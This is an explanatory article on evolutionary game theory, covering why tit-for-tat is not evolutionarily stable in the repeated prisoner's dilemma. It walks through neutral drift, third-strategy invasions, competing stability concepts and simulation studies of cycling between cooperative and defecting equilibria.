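This helps explain a seemingly paradoxical result. In *Cooperation in the Short and in the Long Run*, Young and Foster (1991) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to illustrate how random influences can transform the long-run behaviour of an evolving population, and argued that the change can be more drastic when the noise is smaller. The time a population spends in a state depends on how hard that state is to leave compared with the others. Less noise makes all departures rarer, but those that must go against selection become rarer by a much larger factor than those that need only drift. The bigger populations above, in which chance matters less, show the same effect.

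Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) confirmed the dependence on population size for a related set of strategies. They proved that, for any fixed number of rounds, the long-run outcome becomes always-defect as the population grows. If the game has enough rounds, however, reciprocal strategies prevail over a range of intermediate population sizes. Whether drift ruins cooperation or only interrupts it therefore depends on how large the population is relative to the number of rounds.

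### When conditional play has a cost

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005), the best-known study of the cycle, models always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate in finite populations with mutation. It puts tit-for-tat at a further disadvantage by subtracting a cost from its payoff. With this cost, always-defect was the only evolutionarily stable strategy, but the population still cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back, and its average composition over time could be entirely tit-for-tat.

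If conditional play lowers the payoff, always-cooperate has an advantage whenever defectors are absent, but a small reduction makes little difference in a small population. With a reduction of one percent, from 30 to 29.7, an unconditional cooperator's chance of reaching 45 copies in a population of 100 rises from 1/45 to about 1/36. With a reduction of ten percent, it rises to about 1/10. Tit-for-tat can therefore still last for long periods when the reduction is one percent, but those periods are considerably shorter when it is ten percent.

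Two years later the same team replaced the cost with occasional mistakes and reached the opposite conclusion. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, studied an infinitely repeated game in very large populations with rare mutations. When the only strategies are always-defect and tit-for-tat, the population ends up playing tit-for-tat. When always-cooperate is added, the whole population ends up playing always-defect. Mistakes give unconditional cooperators an advantage among tit-for-tat players, so a single unconditional cooperator has a fair chance of taking over even a huge population. A tit-for-tat mutant's chance of taking over from defectors, however, shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

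The cycle can occur without drift. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied an infinite population, where chance plays no part. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and let partners interact forever without discounting later rounds, so a tit-for-tat player loses nothing by being exploited in the first round. Without mutation or a cost to playing tit-for-tat, the population almost always ends up as some mixture of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. With any such cost, however small, defectors eventually take over.

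Then they added mutation in one direction only, for example from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate. If the cost and the mutation rate are both high, defectors still win. For some lower values the three strategies rise and fall in an endless regular cycle, and for others they settle into a steady mixture with a good deal of cooperation. Each of the six possible one-way mutations produces cycles for some values, and the cycles always run in the same direction.

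This shows that the order of events does not depend on chance or on one particular mutation. It is weaker evidence that cooperation will return after a collapse. With mutation from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, the model has a stable state of universal defection as well as the cycle and the steady mixture, and a population that starts close enough to universal defection stays there. In a finite population, unlike in this model, a few tit-for-tat mutants can multiply by luck and bring the population out of universal defection.

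### Which mutants can appear

All the long-run figures above assume that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, tested how much this assumption matters. They used the eight deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. Three letters, C for cooperate and D for defect, give each strategy's move in the first round, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. Always-cooperate is CCC, tit-for-tat is CCD and always-defect is DDD.

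In one version of their model, any strategy could mutate into any other, and tit-for-tat was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of conditions. Always-defect overtook it only when payoffs had a very strong effect on fitness. In the other version, where a mutation could change only one instruction, always-defect overtook tit-for-tat when that effect was much weaker, and the population spent less time in full cooperation.

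Changing one instruction in tit-for-tat's code turns it into always-cooperate, so the first step towards collapse is still possible. Always-defect differs from tit-for-tat in two instructions, so a single change cannot restore tit-for-tat. One indirect route is through suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT, code DCD), which defects in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Suspicious tit-for-tat always defects among defectors, so it is a neutral mutant and can take over by drift. Two suspicious players also defect on each other forever, earning 10 each. A tit-for-tat mutant among them alternates between being exploited and exploiting, earning about 23.7, so it can spread. Drift can therefore undermine a population of defectors too. But the return to tit-for-tat now requires a neutral step, which each mutant has only a 1/N chance of completing. Before, a tit-for-tat mutant could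 take over directly, with a better chance than that.

Whether the one-instruction rule describes real mutation better depends on how strategies are passed on. If they are genetic, small changes seem more plausible than a jump to an unrelated rule, but nobody knows how genes would encode such strategies. People who learn from each other can switch to a completely different rule at once. García and Traulsen also note that the result depends on which strategies count as neighbours. Under strong selection, swapping the codes of just two strategies makes a different strategy the most common, one that defects once and then always cooperates. Even when mutations are extremely rare, the outcome depends on which ones are possible, so treating them all alike is a substantial assumption.

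The choice of strategies also matters. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) simulated a population of 20 with a mutation probability of 0.001 and a lower temptation payoff, so that T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 1 and 0. Players copied others who did well, and playing tit-for-tat carried no payoff deduction. With only always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat available, the population spent a significant amount of time in mixtures of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, where everyone cooperates. It left these mixtures when drift had made always-cooperate common enough for defectors to invade.

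The lower temptation makes such mixtures harder for defectors to invade than in the worked example. At w = 0.9, the threshold share of unconditional cooperators is 17/27, or about 63 percent, instead of 4/9. In a population of 20, a defector therefore profits only once there are at least 13 unconditional cooperators. Because the population is so small, a single unconditional cooperator still spreads to 13 copies one time in 13.

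When García and Traulsen included all eight strategies, the average level of cooperation was modestly but noticeably lower. The three-strategy set is biased toward cooperation because two of its members, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, cooperate fully with their own kind. If payoffs had no effect and mutation were uniform, a population limited to those three would still be fully cooperative two thirds of the time. With all eight strategies, it would be fully cooperative a quarter of the time, because none of the five added strategies cooperates fully with its own kind.

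The larger set also contains strategies that few modellers would think worth including. One of them cooperates in the first round and then always defects, and it can become about as common as always-defect. García and Traulsen make the same criticism of the 2005 model in which tit-for-tat has a cost. They consider it a good illustration of the cycles but a poor explanation of how cooperation evolves, because the choice of strategies favours cooperation. The figure of just under 80 percent for tit-for-tat in a population of 100 comes from the same three strategies and has the same bias.

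## How a third strategy turns the tie into a disadvantage

Drift can carry a more lenient strategy through a tit-for-tat population only by luck, and in a large population this also takes a long time. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, described a route that requires neither luck nor a long time. Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats earn the same against each other, so any difference in their payoffs must come from playing against other strategies. If a few players use a third strategy against which tit-for-two-tats does better, selection favours tit-for-two-tats.

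### Suspicious tit-for-tat breaks the tie

The third strategy in the standard example is suspicious tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, its opening defection echoes back and forth until the game ends. The tit-for-tat player retaliates in round two, just as the suspicious player copies the cooperation of round one, and in round three they swap again. The tit-for-tat player earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on:

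V(TFT, STFT) = (S + wT)/(1 − w²) = 4.5/0.19 = 23.68

A tit-for-two-tats player lets the single defection pass. The suspicious player copies its cooperation, and both cooperate from round two on:

V(TF2T, STFT) = S + wR/(1 − w) = 0 + 27 = 27

| Player's strategy | Partner plays TFT | Partner plays TF2T | Partner plays STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| **TF2T** | 30 | 30 | 27 |
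| **STFT** | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

Tit-for-two-tats comes out ahead whenever steady cooperation from round two is worth more than alternation:

R/(1 − w) > (T + wS)/(1 − w²), or w > (T − R)/(R − S).

This same inequality makes it unprofitable to alternate between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat, and Axelrod and Hamilton's threshold already includes it. Brembs notes that tit-for-two-tats therefore has the advantage whenever their condition holds, although w must be strictly above the threshold. Retaliating against suspicious tit-for-tat is thus the wrong response when relationships are long enough to make tit-for-tat an equilibrium.

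If suspicious players make up a share s of the population, tit-for-two-tats earns 3.32s more on average than tit-for-tat. This advantage matters only if suspicious players keep arriving, because they earn 26.3 in a tit-for-tat population while everyone else earns 30. If they arrive only once, as 1% of the population, they die out before raising the share of tit-for-two-tats by even 1% of its starting value.

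The example therefore assumes that mutation keeps suspicious tit-for-tat rare but present. If one birth in a thousand produces a suspicious player, such players make up about 0.8 percent of a tit-for-tat population, and tit-for-two-tats earns about 0.09 percent more than tit-for-tat. Chance outweighs this small difference in a population of 100, but in a population of a million, tit-for-two-tats would grow from one player in a thousand to half the population in six or seven thousand generations. The mechanism therefore works most reliably in large populations, where drift is slowest.

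Suspicious tit-for-tat also benefits from tit-for-two-tats, earning 32 against it instead of the 30 from mutual cooperation, because its opening defection goes unpunished. Once tit-for-two-tats makes up more than 35/54 (about 65 percent) of the population, suspicious players earn more than everyone else and spread without help from mutation. They cannot take over, because they earn only 10 from each other. With these three strategies, the population settles at 17 tit-for-two-tats players for every 2 suspicious ones, and both types average 29.7. A tit-for-tat player would average 29.3 there, so tit-for-tat cannot return.

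So far cooperation has hardly suffered, since the average payoff is only about one percent lower than before. But tit-for-two-tats never punishes a partner who avoids defecting twice in a row. A player who alternates between defection and cooperation earns 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on against it, for a total of 40.5, and would spread quickly. The same player earns only 26.3 against tit-for-tat, so losing tit-for-tat has left the population vulnerable to alternating players.

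### The proof for every pure strategy

Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem uses a different test of stability from Maynard Smith's. Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, puts the two side by side. Under Boyd and Lorberbaum's test, a resident strategy I is stable if, for every alternative J, either

V(I, I) > V(J, I)

or

V(I, I) = V(J, I) and V(I, Z) ≥ V(J, Z) for every strategy Z.

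A strategy can pass this test even if neutral mutants can drift through the population, as long as no third strategy could ever give those mutants an advantage. The test therefore addresses a natural objection to the proof by ties, that a mutant earning the same as everyone else does no harm. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, because Maynard Smith's definition excludes even harmless ties but considers only one kind of mutant at a time. Bendor and Swistak (1998), in *Evolutionary Equilibria*, also concluded that any claim of stability in a repeated game has to hold against mixed groups of mutants.

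The proof has to show that every pure strategy I has a neutral mutant J and a third strategy Z for which V(J, Z) > V(I, Z). One way to build them uses the first few rounds:

1. Z opens with the move that I does not open with, which players who use I never see from each other.
2. J plays exactly like I unless the partner opens as Z does. After that opening, J gives the opposite response in round two and cooperates from round three on. It still ties with I when only those two strategies are present.
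3. Z cooperates from round three on if the partner gave J's response in round two. If the partner gave I's response, Z defects from then on.

From round three on, strategy J earns R per round against Z, while strategy I earns at most P. If strategy I cooperates in round two, J defects in that round instead, which also gives it a higher payoff there, so J does better than strategy I for any w above zero.

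If I would have defected in round two, as tit-for-tat does after an opening defection, J has to cooperate and gives something up. The cost depends on what Z does in round two. If Z defects, J earns S instead of P, and the later gain makes up for this if

w(R − P)/(1 − w) > P − S, or w > (P − S)/(R − S).

If Z cooperates, J earns R instead of T, and the condition becomes

w(R − P)/(1 − w) > T − R, or w > (T − R)/(T − P).

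With the standard payoffs these thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. Either version of Z will do, so the proof needs only the smaller one. This agrees with the condition that Brembs attributes to the 1987 paper:

w > min[(T − R)/(T − P), (P − S)/(R − S)].

Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only when w is at least 2/3, so the condition holds wherever anyone would claim that tit-for-tat is stable.

A weaker condition is also sufficient. If Z keeps cooperating even while J defects on it, J earns T per round, and the threshold falls to 1/5. No choice of Z can lower it further. When w is 1/5 or less, a later round is so unlikely that no reward can make up for cooperating even once, so always-defect passes the test. The theorem's title omits this exception, which matters only for very short relationships.

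Always-defect is also unstable in longer relationships, as the strategies already introduced show. If a few tit-for-tat players are present among defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat earns 26.3 from each of them, while always-defect earns 14. Selection then favours the suspicious players, so they can spread without drift and make it possible for tit-for-tat to spread too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect populations to end up defecting.

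*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports more generally that every Nash equilibrium can be destabilised by some sequence of mutants. All of these results assume that the necessary mutants can appear. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies a version where players take turns, reports some equilibria that withstand mutation, but attributes this partly to the restricted set of strategies in its model.

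### Intruders that favour tit-for-tat

The theorem says that some third strategy puts tit-for-tat at a disadvantage. Other third strategies do the opposite:

| Rare intruder | TFT earns | TF2T earns | Strategy with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 23.7 | 27 | TF2T |
| **Always-defect** | 9 | 8.1 | TFT |
| **Alternates, starting with defection** | 23.7 | 14.2 | TFT |
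| **Defects once, then always cooperates** | 28.8 | 27 | TFT |

Suspicious tit-for-tat and the alternating player make the same moves against tit-for-tat, so a tit-for-tat player could not tell them apart even after the game. Forgiving the first defection gains 3.3 against suspicious tit-for-tat but loses 9.5 against the alternating player. The best response to a defection therefore depends on how the partner would have reacted to forgiveness.

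When several intruders are present, which strategy selection favors depends on their relative numbers. Let d be the share of always-defect players and s the share of suspicious tit-for-tat players, both small. Compared with tit-for-two-tats, tit-for-tat gains 0.9d against always-defect and loses 3.32s against suspicious tit-for-tat, so it does better only if always-defect is more than about 3.7 times as common as suspicious tit-for-tat.

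Mutation alone is unlikely to produce that ratio. In a tit-for-tat population, suspicious players earn 26.3 and defectors earn 14, so suspicious players survive longer and would be more than four times as common as defectors if both appeared equally often. To give tit-for-tat the lead, mutation would have to produce defectors sixteen times as often as suspicious players. The situation is different if a fixed share of individuals always defect, because their low payoff does not remove them.

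Always-cooperate also gains from suspicious tit-for-tat. Like tit-for-two-tats, it earns 27 from a suspicious player, but it earns 0 from a defector, so defectors hurt it much more than they hurt tit-for-two-tats. Tit-for-tat does better than always-cooperate if mutation produces defectors more than 1.6 times as often as suspicious players. Below that ratio, defectors are too rare to slow the spread of always-cooperate as they did in the previous section, and selection adds to the drift toward it.

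The result can reverse if mutation also produces the alternating player, at the same rate as the other two. Its effect is nearly three times as large as that of suspicious tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat then leads both of its more lenient rivals. The strategy that defects once and then always cooperates has an equally large effect. It lowers tit-for-two-tats' score by only 1.8 per encounter, but it earns 29.3 among tit-for-tat players, so it survives much longer than the other intruders.

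The range of possible mutants therefore matters here as much as it did for drift. If a mutation can change only one instruction, as in one version of García and Traulsen's model, tit-for-tat has three direct mutants: always-cooperate, suspicious tit-for-tat, and a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects. Against the third, tit-for-tat earns 8.1 more per encounter than always-cooperate does, but that mutant earns only 15.6 among tit-for-tat players and disappears quickly. If mutation produces it as often as suspicious tit-for-tat, suspicious players are nearly four times as common, and always-cooperate has the net advantage.

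Schlag found that, among finite automata, a third strategy can either help or hurt the resident strategy. In one case, the third strategy exploits a look-alike of Tat for Tit that does not retaliate, but ends up cooperating with Tat for Tit. With his payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −1, very patient players and negligible costs, Tat for Tit earns about 3 a round against this automaton, while the look-alike earns about −1. As long as such automata are present, the population can return to a mixture of Tat for Tit and a limited share of look-alikes after a small disturbance. For most other equilibrium strategies, under an added condition on the payoffs, he found that look-alikes and mutants could do well together and outgrow the resident, as in Boyd and Lorberbaum's example.

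Simulations with many more strategies suggest that variety can help cooperation overall. Tkadlec and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found this effect in populations of up to 200. Nowak studied larger populations in a game where a cooperator loses nearly as much as the partner gains. With 1,000 players and strong selection, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation probability was below 0.0001. At mutation probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, it cooperated nearly all the time.

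Nowak's explanation is that mutation in a large population can maintain a diverse mix of strategies, which slows the drift towards always-cooperate. In a population of 100, more mutation shortened periods of both cooperation and defection. The shorter periods of defection help explain how mutation could raise the overall level of cooperation in small populations too. However, his players sometimes make mistakes, so their strategies are not exactly tied to begin with. The simulations show how a broad mixture of mutants affects overall cooperation, but do not isolate the effect of a third strategy on a tie.

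*No Pure Strategy Is Stable*, a short essay on a personal website, raises a practical objection to the theorem. It accepts the proof but suggests that small penalties for using a more complex strategy may outweigh the effects of rare mutants. As an automaton, tit-for-two-tats needs three states, one more than tit-for-tat. When one birth in a thousand produces a suspicious player, tit-for-two-tats gains only about 0.003 a round, so a penalty of 0.01 per state would more than cancel the gain. But the same penalty would add to the advantage of always-cooperate, which needs fewer states than tit-for-tat.

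### Strategies that randomise

Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem covers only pure strategies. In *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware considered finite mixtures of pure strategies, which also have neutral mutants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selten, Boyd and Lorberbaum, and Farrell and Ware all used slightly different definitions of stability, but each found that no strategy met theirs. In 1990, Louis Marinoff also argued, against Axelrod and Hamilton, that the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy. A published reply called his argument flawed, but the other proofs do not depend on it.

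Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that randomise. The argument from unused histories fails for those that randomise in every round, but mutants can tie with them for another reason. Suppose a strategy is a best reply to itself and sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects after a certain history. If that history ever occurs, both moves must be equally good, or the player would do better to choose one of them every time. A mutant that always cooperates after that history therefore ties with the resident, as does one that always defects.

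Randomising replaces one source of ties with another, because the resident ties with two mutants that each make one of the two moves it randomises between. A third strategy can reward one of these moves more than the other. The resident's payoff against that strategy is a weighted average of the two mutants' payoffs, so one of the mutants must do better than the resident.

This argument depends on mutants that are more consistent than the resident. In *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, Lorberbaum, Bohning and colleagues (2002) asked what happens if no player can be perfectly consistent. They required the probability of cooperating after any history to lie between e and 1 − e, where e is a small positive number, so every history sometimes occurs.

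They proved that an evolutionarily stable strategy in this setting must use one of the two extreme probabilities after every history. Such a strategy can be stable because no mutant can make the strategy's preferred moves more reliably than the strategy itself does. They concluded that the absence of stable strategies may be a mathematical technicality that depends on implausibly perfect players. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* had already shown that mistakes can make a pure strategy stable.

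They found that if e is small enough, exactly three of the strategies that remember only the last round are stable, and tit-for-tat is not one of them. One is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after P or S. The others are always-defect and a version of grim trigger that cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

The student draft *n-Move Memory Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clemens, 2013) adds that the two cooperative strategies qualify only for some payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift requires 2R > T + P, and the version of grim trigger requires R + 2S < 3P. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both sides equal 6 in the first inequality and 3 in the second. Neither inequality holds, so only always-defect, of the three strategies, meets its condition.

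The list may be unreliable because David Housman, in comments attached to the draft, offered a counterexample to a step in the 2002 proof. The step is the claim that the best response to a strategy with one round of memory never needs a longer memory. Tit-for-tat's absence from the list does not depend on this step, because forgiving another tit-for-tat player's mistaken defection yields a higher payoff than retaliating.

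## What kind of stability tit-for-tat does have

Axelrod and Hamilton had claimed that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, and three pairs of authors had replied that no strategy in the repeated game is. In a series of papers starting in 1995, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak reconciled the two positions by distinguishing two kinds of stability. A strategy is strongly stable if the players who use it drive out every small group of newcomers. It is weakly stable if no small group of newcomers can drive those players out. Tit-for-tat is weakly stable whenever w is above 2/3, but it is not strongly stable at any w, because nothing removes its neutral mutants.

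### Weak and strong stability

Definitions of stability also differ in the invasions they cover. As Kuhn sets out, the newcomers may all use one strategy or may use several, and the result may hold under every rule by which successful strategies spread or only when each strategy grows in proportion to its payoff. Maynard Smith's condition and the one that Bendor and Swistak proposed compare as follows:

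| | ESS | Weak stability |
|---|---|---|
| **Against residents** | V(I, I) ≥ V(J, I) | V(I, I) ≥ V(J, I) |
| **After a tie, against mutants** | V(I, J) > V(J, J) | V(I, J) ≥ V(J, J) |
| **Small invasions covered** | One mutant strategy at a time | One mutant strategy or any mixture |
| **Result** | The mutants die out | The residents survive |
| **Rule of growth** | Any | In proportion to payoff |

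Weak stability and neutral stability have the same payoff condition. It compares the resident with a single mutant strategy, but a resident that meets it also resists small groups of different mutants. Boyd and Lorberbaum's example does not contradict this, because it requires mutation to keep supplying suspicious players, whereas Bendor and Swistak's definition covers only a single invasion.

Weak stability rules out always-cooperate, which defectors exploit, and tit-for-two-tats, which alternating players exploit. But many other strategies are weakly stable, including always-defect and grim trigger. Bendor and Swistak proved that if w is high enough, weakly stable strategies exist with every degree of cooperation from none to full. They therefore needed a finer measure to distinguish tit-for-tat from the rest.

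### How large an invasion tit-for-tat can withstand

Their measure is the minimal stabilising frequency, the share of the population that a strategy needs to resist any mix of invading strategies. It is never below one half, because no strategy can resist every invading group that is as large as its own group.

An example shows why tit-for-tat needs at least half. Suppose the invaders all open with a defection and use it as a badge. If the partner also opened with a defection, they cooperate from then on. If the partner opened with cooperation, they defect for the rest of the game. Call this the club strategy:

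| Player's strategy | Partner plays TFT | Partner plays the club strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 |
| **Club strategy** | 14 | 28 |

If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, they do better than the club if

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 28(1 − x),

which means x > 19/35, or about 54 percent. Below that share the club takes over.

Tit-for-tat players and club members each cooperate within their own group and end up in mutual defection with the other, so which group does better depends mainly on which is larger. The opening round also matters, because club members exploit tit-for-tat in that round but defect on each other, though it has less effect as games get longer. At w = 0.99, tit-for-tat needs 50.4 percent of the population to do better than the club, and this threshold approaches one half as w approaches 1.

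Always-defect needs a far larger share of the population to resist tit-for-tat. Because tit-for-tat's invasion barrier is 1/17, defectors must make up more than 16/17 of the population, or about 94 percent. At w = 0.99, they need about 99.5 percent.

Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, proved that these examples reflect a general pattern in which less efficient strategies need a larger share of the population to be stable, and strategies of pure defection are the least robust. As w approaches 1, the minimal stabilising frequency approaches one half for every strategy that is nice and always defects in the round after its opponent defects. They also proved a partial converse, that a strategy whose minimal frequency approaches one half must cooperate in all but a finite number of rounds of an infinitely repeated game.

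They concluded that part of Axelrod's account is false but that his main intuition was right. Retaliatory cooperation is the equilibrium "easiest to reach and retain". The result does not favor tit-for-tat over grim trigger, which is also nice and retaliates immediately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the minimal stabilising frequency does not ensure lasting protection, because it describes resistance to only one invasion. A series of small invasions, each harmless in itself, can bring the residents below the share they need. Suppose groups of unconditional cooperators, each making up 5 percent of the population, arrive one after another and replace residents at random. Selection removes none of them. After twelve such groups, tit-for-tat is down to 54 percent and unconditional cooperators make up 46 percent, above the 4/9 at which defectors can enter. Drift can have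 the same effect without any newcomers.

The danger to the population depends on which strategy the newcomers play, not just on tit-for-tat's share. If the twelve groups played grim trigger instead, tit-for-tat would also fall to 54 percent of the population, but a defector would still earn only 14 against each opponent.

### Robustness against indirect invasions

van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, offered a concept that separates harmless neutral mutants from dangerous ones. A mutant has an advantage over a resident, in this sense, if it earns more against residents, or if it ties there and earns more against mutants.

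A strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no mutant has an advantage over it and no series of neutral steps leads from it to a strategy that some mutant has an advantage over. Tit-for-tat fails this test when always-cooperate and always-defect are both available, because always-cooperate is neutral towards tit-for-tat and always-defect has an advantage over always-cooperate.

When the only available strategies are tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect, tit-for-tat is still not an ESS, because it ties with grim trigger. But a small group of defectors always dies out, however the population drifts between tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The set of all mixtures of those two strategies is therefore stable, although selection doesn't favor any one mixture over another.

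Robustness in this sense is weaker than the ESS condition and stronger than neutral stability. It also differs from Boyd and Lorberbaum's test, which a resident strategy fails if some third strategy could give a neutral mutant an advantage over the resident. With only tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect, tit-for-tat passes their test, because always-cooperate never earns more than tit-for-tat against any of the three. But tit-for-tat is not robust in van Veelen's sense, because always-defect can invade once enough of the population has switched to always-cooperate.

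### A way out of every equilibrium

With a full set of strategies, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shares tit-for-tat's weakness if w is large enough. García and van Veelen proved in 2016 that each one has a neutral mutant that can drift in and create an advantage for a second mutant. Their theorem also applies to other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, van Veelen (2007) had already found indirect routes towards both more and less cooperation.

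For pure strategies, an outline of the construction has two cases. In the first, S is an equilibrium strategy whose users cooperate with each other in at least some rounds. Two S players follow the same plan and see the same history, so in any round they either both cooperate or both defect. The mutant copies S, except that in rounds where two S players would both cooperate, it reacts to a partner's defection as if it were cooperation. It responds to all other moves as S does, so it plays the same moves as S against both S and its own kind, and is therefore neutral.

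The second mutant is always-defect. The neutral mutant does not retaliate against it, so always-defect earns T in every round in which two neutral mutants would have earned R, and P in every other round, as they would. It therefore has an advantage over them. When S is tit-for-tat, the neutral mutant is always-cooperate, and the construction gives the familiar path from tit-for-tat through always-cooperate to always-defect. Van Veelen and García use this kind of neutral mutant, which ignores defection, in their work on complexity costs.

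The other case is a strategy whose users always defect on each other. Here the neutral mutant also opens with a defection, but if its partner opens with cooperation, it cooperates for as long as the partner does. Nobody in the resident population opens with cooperation, so the difference has no effect. The second mutant opens with cooperation and keeps cooperating if the partner responds. Among the neutral mutants, it gives up P − S in the first round and gains R − P in every later one, so it has an advantage if

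w(R − P)/(1 − w) > P − S.

With the standard payoffs, this means w > 1/3, so a population of defectors is open to indirect invasion at every w for which tit-for-tat is an equilibrium.

### From defection to tit-for-tat

Among defectors, suspicious tit-for-tat can play the part of the neutral mutant. Drift could carry it through the whole population, but a rare tit-for-tat player gains long before that. Such a player earns 9 from each defector and 23.68 from each suspicious player, while the residents earn 10. If s is the share of suspicious players, tit-for-tat does better than the residents if

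9(1 − s) + 23.68s > 10,

which means s > 1/14.68, or just under 7 percent.

Once tit-for-tat has entered, its position improves. Suspicious players earn 26.3 from a tit-for-tat player, while unconditional defectors earn 14, so suspicious players increase relative to defectors as tit-for-tat spreads. Tit-for-tat earns more than suspicious tit-for-tat against both tit-for-tat and suspicious players. In a very large population, where chance plays no part after the start, tit-for-tat takes over completely, whereas defectors that enter a cooperative population just above the 4/9 threshold eventually disappear.

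The neutral step is also shorter. In a population of 100, a suspicious mutant's line has to reach 7 copies, compared with 45 for an unconditional cooperator's, and it does so about one time in seven. With only 7 suspicious players, a tit-for-tat mutant has almost no advantage and usually dies out by chance. If suspicious players drift up to 20 percent, tit-for-tat earns 11.9 against the residents' 10, which gives it a real chance of spreading.

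This route matters most in large populations. Tit-for-tat has practically no chance of displacing 10,000 defectors directly, but suspicious tit-for-tat can reach the 682 copies it needs by drift alone. Each mutant has about a 1 in 682 chance of getting there, but larger populations produce more mutants, which makes up for the low odds, as it does with unconditional cooperators. The bleak outlook for large populations was therefore partly a result of leaving out suspicious tit-for-tat.

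These figures describe one path with one set of payoffs, so they don't show that cooperation is generally easier to reach than to lose. At w = 2/3, suspicious players must make up 25 percent of a population of defectors before tit-for-tat gains, and unconditional cooperators must make up the same share of a tit-for-tat population before a defector gains. The threshold for escape also depends on the second mutant's strategy. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the escape at w = 3/4 with a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. This strategy avoids the alternating defections against suspicious tit-for-tat, but it loses one more round than tit-for-tat does to every unconditional defector. At w = 0.9 with the payoffs used here, it gains only once suspicious players exceed 10 percent of the population.

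### What the simulations found

The theorem proves that every equilibrium has an indirect way out, but not that populations usually leave that way. They could also leave when a mutant that earns less than the residents spreads by luck. García and van Veelen tested how populations usually leave, using simulations that weren't limited to a short list of strategies chosen beforehand.

Their players were finite automata with no limit on the number of states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move a state prescribes, or change which state follows a given move by the partner. A series of such mutations can turn any automaton into any other, so every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out can eventually appear. Finite automata cannot represent every possible strategy, but they can approximate any deterministic one as closely as desired.

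Every run started with unconditional defectors. In each generation, the program paired the players at random, and each pair played one repeated game. The program then drew a whole new generation, choosing parents with probability proportional to their payoffs. The example runs used T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a continuation probability of 0.75, a mutation probability of 0.0001, and populations of 512 and 1,024.

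To find out whether a population was in equilibrium, García and van Veelen needed the best possible reply to whatever automaton had become common. Comparing it with every rival is impossible, since there are infinitely many. Their program instead calculates, for each state of the automaton, the most that a partner can still earn from there. Take tit-for-tat with the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, and let c be this value when it is about to cooperate and d the value when it is about to defect. Then

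c = max(3 + 0.9c, 5 + 0.9d)

d = max(0 + 0.9c, 1 + 0.9d).

In each line, the first term is the value of cooperating now and the second is the value of defecting. The program starts with values of zero and applies the equations repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most w, so the values converge, here to c = 30 and d = 27. Tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself, which is the most any strategy can earn against it, so the program classifies tit-for-tat as an equilibrium.

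A simulated population is never quite uniform, because mutants keep appearing. García and van Veelen therefore described each population by the smallest number of strategies that together made up 90 percent of it, and treated it as uniform if one strategy was enough. They counted an indirect invasion when a population left an equilibrium through one or more neutral mutants followed by a mutant with an advantage. If a mutant spread despite a disadvantage, they counted that as another kind of invasion.

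In large populations, almost all the strategies that became established were equilibria. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000. Populations moved between equilibria with different levels of cooperation and did not settle permanently on any of them.

The 90 percent rule affects these counts. A stricter rule would count every stray mutant as a departure, and a looser one would hide mixtures of two strategies. The theory still predicts the increase with population size, because a disadvantaged mutant is less likely to succeed by luck in a larger population, while neutral mutants can still drift. The percentages describe only how equilibria ended, so a population could still cooperate for long periods between transitions.

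García and van Veelen also argue that more intelligent strategies would not stop the cycles. The theorem covers all deterministic strategies, including some that no computer could carry out, so more memory or computing power cannot make any of them robust. They expect the average level of cooperation to depend more on which mutants appear, and how often, than on how sophisticated the players are. They used only one possible mutation rule, so the amount of cooperation in these runs is a less general result than the finding that every equilibrium was temporary.

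### When complexity lowers payoffs

Always-defect is the only ESS when each state of an automaton lowers its payoff by a small amount k per round. Van Veelen and García proved that always-defect then also has a uniform invasion barrier, a single population share below which every mutant strategy dies out. With the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, this barrier is about 1/17 when k is very small.

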